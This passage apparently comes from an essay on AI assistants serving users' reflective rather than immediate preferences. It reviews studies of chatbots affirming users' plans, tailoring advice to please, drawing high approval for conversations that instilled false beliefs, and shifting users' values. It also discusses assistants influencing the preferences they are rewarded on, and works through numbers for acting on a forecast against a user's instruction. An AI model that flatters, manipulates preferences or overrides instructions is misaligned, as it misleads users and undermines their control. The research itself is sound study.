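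In the main experiment, 6,488 participants reacted to 42 posts and then received a recommendation for one of ten other articles. One group got the article the system predicted they would most want to read, a second got the one it predicted they would ideally want to read, and a third got a random article. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whether or not they wanted to. The table compares the first two groups, using only the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions favored different articles. Apart from the first row, the figures are ratings out of 7.

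| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Before reading: expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| After reading: felt that the article had made them better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People gave better ratings on several measures to articles they were less likely to choose. They were also willing to pay about a fifth more per month for the service designed to match their ideals. This is the best evidence so far that an assistant can get more approval by aiming for something other than what its user would pick.

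But reading the articles contributed little to that approval. The gap between the two systems in how much better off people felt was 0.69 points before they read anything and 0.71 afterwards. The system that aimed at ideals was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People may have decided from the headlines which article was more worthwhile and kept that opinion. They gave their final ratings straight after reading, so we don't know whether anyone later remembered the tips or saved money because of them.

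The experiment also didn't establish what people would consider ideal after more thought. They rated 52 articles one after another, without extra time or information to help them decide what they would ideally read. Someone's ideal can be an unexamined idea of what a sensible person reads. After a week's thought, she might decide that she reads enough about pensions at work and would like some gossip in the evening. Which recommendation was better for her also depends on the measure, because people enjoyed the ideal articles half a point less.

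### Ratings two days later

There is little data on how people later judge an assistant's help. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed eight people for two weeks with a browser extension. It prompted them to rate a chatbot's answers on topics such as travel, shopping and homework, and to rate them again when they received an email that seemed related. It captured 182 conversations, but people rated only 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

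The clearest change was in trust. People changed their trust rating 40 times, 32 of them downward. A shift this consistent would arise by chance between 4 and 5 times in 100. However, the researchers tested five qualities and found no significant change in the other four, so the result for trust could easily be luck.

The participants' explanations are more informative. One had relied on a chatbot's answer and confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their rating of an answer after reading several research papers. Both had learned something new, like the teacher who went back to the bright flat at night. They might have kept their original ratings if they had only thought about the answers for two days.

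The second questionnaire reminded people of the conversation and asked whether they would now rate it differently, which may have encouraged them to change their ratings. One participant said that the repeated surveys made them more suspicious of the chatbot's habit of agreeing. More than two-thirds of the conversations concerned homework, so the ratings are little evidence of whether someone would stand by a decision such as signing a lease or changing careers.

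### Conversations that users liked and sometimes regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by whether they could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't their own, or to actions at odds with their values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. All three risks were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

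The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Training an assistant on such ratings may therefore encourage the behaviour that worried the researchers. But a conversation that could distort somebody's judgement may not have done so, and some users may have been glad to let Claude decide.

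In a much smaller number of conversations, users reported what happened next. One group of about 50 users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped them word. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their values unsurprisingly got lower ratings than average, since the researchers often identified them by the user's regret.

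Users who had come to believe something false, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them, mostly kept believing it, and their conversations were rated higher than average. So ratings were low when people had discovered a problem and high when they hadn't, even though some of those who hadn't were losing money and damaging their relationships.

We can't use Sharma and colleagues' study to estimate how often people regret an assistant's help. They saw each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only when a user came back to the same conversation and expressed it. Someone who regretted a message a month later would probably tell a friend instead.

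### Talking to a chatbot can change what matters

An assistant that asks questions and leaves the choice to the teacher may still influence her. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. In each of three rounds, participants wrote about a different dilemma and completed a questionnaire about their values. In the second round, some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots to support the person's thinking without recommending an action or promoting any values. The others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI.

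Compared with people who had read the list, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, especially their own advancement, relative to their obligations to others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations and was similar for all three chatbots. It had almost disappeared by the third round, which involved no AI. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how much they had shifted, so asking users whether an assistant seems trustworthy is unlikely to reveal this kind of influence.

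The change resembles the temporary shift in weights that Wilson proposed to explain the poster experiment. If the teacher signed a lease straight after a conversation like this, she might choose by weights she would no longer hold the next day. Waiting before signing would reduce that risk. However, the participants were advising strangers, and the chatbots didn't make their advice noticeably more alike. The experiment doesn't show whether such a brief shift is large enough to change a decision about someone's own life.

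When real money was at stake, advice had no detectable effect on how much people promised to charity. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who first talked to ChatGPT promised an average of £25.80, those who talked to another participant £28.30, and those who got no advice £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the results can't exclude a reduction of about £10 from talking to ChatGPT.

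Participants nevertheless found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than the human advice, and ChatGPT itself more trustworthy. It affirmed what they planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to, which may be why people liked the advice and why it had so little effect.

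High ratings therefore don't show that an assistant has helped someone choose better, or even differently, and neither does the person following its advice. Maier and colleagues cite work by Lennart Luettgau and his collaborators, who found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that the advice didn't improve their well-being.

### Learning from reflection, and limiting influence

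Researchers have proposed ways to build reflection into how an assistant learns. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that people construct preferences while answering questions, and designed a conversation to help them do it carefully. In one of their studies, people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game where computer-controlled characters pick apples in each other's orchards. It works in four steps:

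1. The person looks at several varied examples of a character's behaviour and explains whether each is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as who owns the orchard, and suggests others they might consider.
3. The person says which features matter and why, and can change their mind.
4. The system finds the new example it is least sure about and asks the person to judge it.

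To find that example, the system compares the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers:

$$\text{uncertainty} = 1-\left|p_{\text{respectful}}-p_{\text{disrespectful}}\right|.$$

The uncertainty is 0.2 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so there is little point in asking, and it rises to 1 when both are 0.5. An assistant could use the same rule to decide which of the teacher's preferences to ask her about.

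Across two studies with 30 participants, the system predicted people's later judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a version without the reflective conversation. But participants gave those judgements straight after the conversation, so the system may have influenced them. If it had suggested that ownership mattered, and a participant then judged every scenario by ownership, its predictions would have been more accurate partly because of that suggestion. To check this, Blair and colleagues could have asked people to judge the same scenarios before the conversation and again a month later.

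*Constructive Alignment* also starts from the idea that people construct their preferences, but focuses more on limiting an AI's influence on them. It assumes that the AI's actions continually change a user's preferences, and would permit only changes that meet several conditions, including that the user endorses them on reflection. This would exclude an assistant that made the teacher dependent on it in a way she resented.

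Requiring a user's approval might not rule out an assistant that made her dependent and content, just as the victims of Carlsmith's brainwasher would approve of him. The paper therefore needs its separate requirement that users be protected from manipulation.

### When an assistant produces its own approval

The same difficulty arises when developers reward a system for users' later approval. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that a user could read all three articles a model might have recommended before judging how well it had respected her preferences. This would improve on Khambatta's experiment, where people read one article and had nothing to compare it with. But the paper warns that a model may be able to influence the preferences that determine its reward, and that aiming at a poor approximation of what users would want on reflection could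 undermine the autonomy this approach is supposed to protect.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most AI systems that interact with people will affect their preferences, even if no designer intends it. It is already easy to build a system that pushes people toward a chosen result, such as buying more, but much harder to build one that doesn't influence them in unwanted ways as a side effect.

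An assistant could make its own forecast come true, as Sharadin warned, by mentioning noise whenever the teacher talked about housing. To test whether users' approval reflects good forecasts, researchers could have the assistant recommend the option it forecasts they will prefer to a random half of users, and an equally reasonable alternative to the rest. If 90 per cent of both groups were happy with the result, their approval would not show whether the forecasts were good. If 90 per cent of the first group were happy but only 60 per cent of the second, the forecasts would have contained information about what suited people. The method would be acceptable for films or restaurants, where a poor recommendation spoils one evening.

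### An illustration: acting on a forecast or asking

Even an imperfect forecast might be worth acting on if asking the user takes too long. The following numbers are invented, but they show what the decision depends on. Suppose the teacher has told her assistant to take the bright flat, and it forecasts that she would choose the quiet one after a week's thought. The forecast has a 0.7 chance of being right. Getting her the flat she would choose after thinking is worth 10, and getting her the other one costs 15, because she would have to move again. If the assistant acts on its forecast, the result is on average worth

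$$0.7(10)-0.3(15)=2.5.$$

Alternatively, it could ask her about the noise, the commute and the light, and then sign for whichever flat she picks. Suppose this costs 1 in time and bother, and leads to the right choice with a chance of 0.9:

$$0.9(10)-0.1(15)-1=6.5.$$

Asking is better than acting on the forecast by 4. With no penalty for asking, it would be worth 7.5, which is 5 more than acting. Acting is therefore better only if the penalty is more than 5, which could happen if the letting agent wants an answer within minutes and the teacher is in the middle of a lesson. If the penalty is still 1, acting is better only if the forecast has a more than 0.86 chance of being right.

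Smaller stakes can make acting better than asking. If the assistant is buying bread, the right loaf might be worth 1 and the wrong one −1.5. With the same chances and the same penalty for asking, acting is worth 0.25 and asking is worth −0.25, so the assistant should buy the bread without asking.

The 0.9 is hard to justify from the evidence. Nobody has measured how often a few questions from an assistant lead people to the choice they would make after a week. Rahman's experiment suggests that the conversation can briefly shift what people care about. If the teacher's choice depends on which flat the assistant asks about first, there may also be no right choice for the 0.9 to refer to.

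The 0.7 is easy to overestimate because it has to be the chance that the forecast is right when it contradicts the user. The AI that was right about 82 people out of 100 would look good enough by its overall record, but it was right in only 12 of the 22 cases where it predicted a change of mind. With the values for the flats, acting on those 22 predictions would be worth about −1.4 on average, following the users' instructions about −3.6, and asking 6.5 if the 0.9 held. A forecast that is too unreliable to act on can therefore still be useful for deciding whom to ask.
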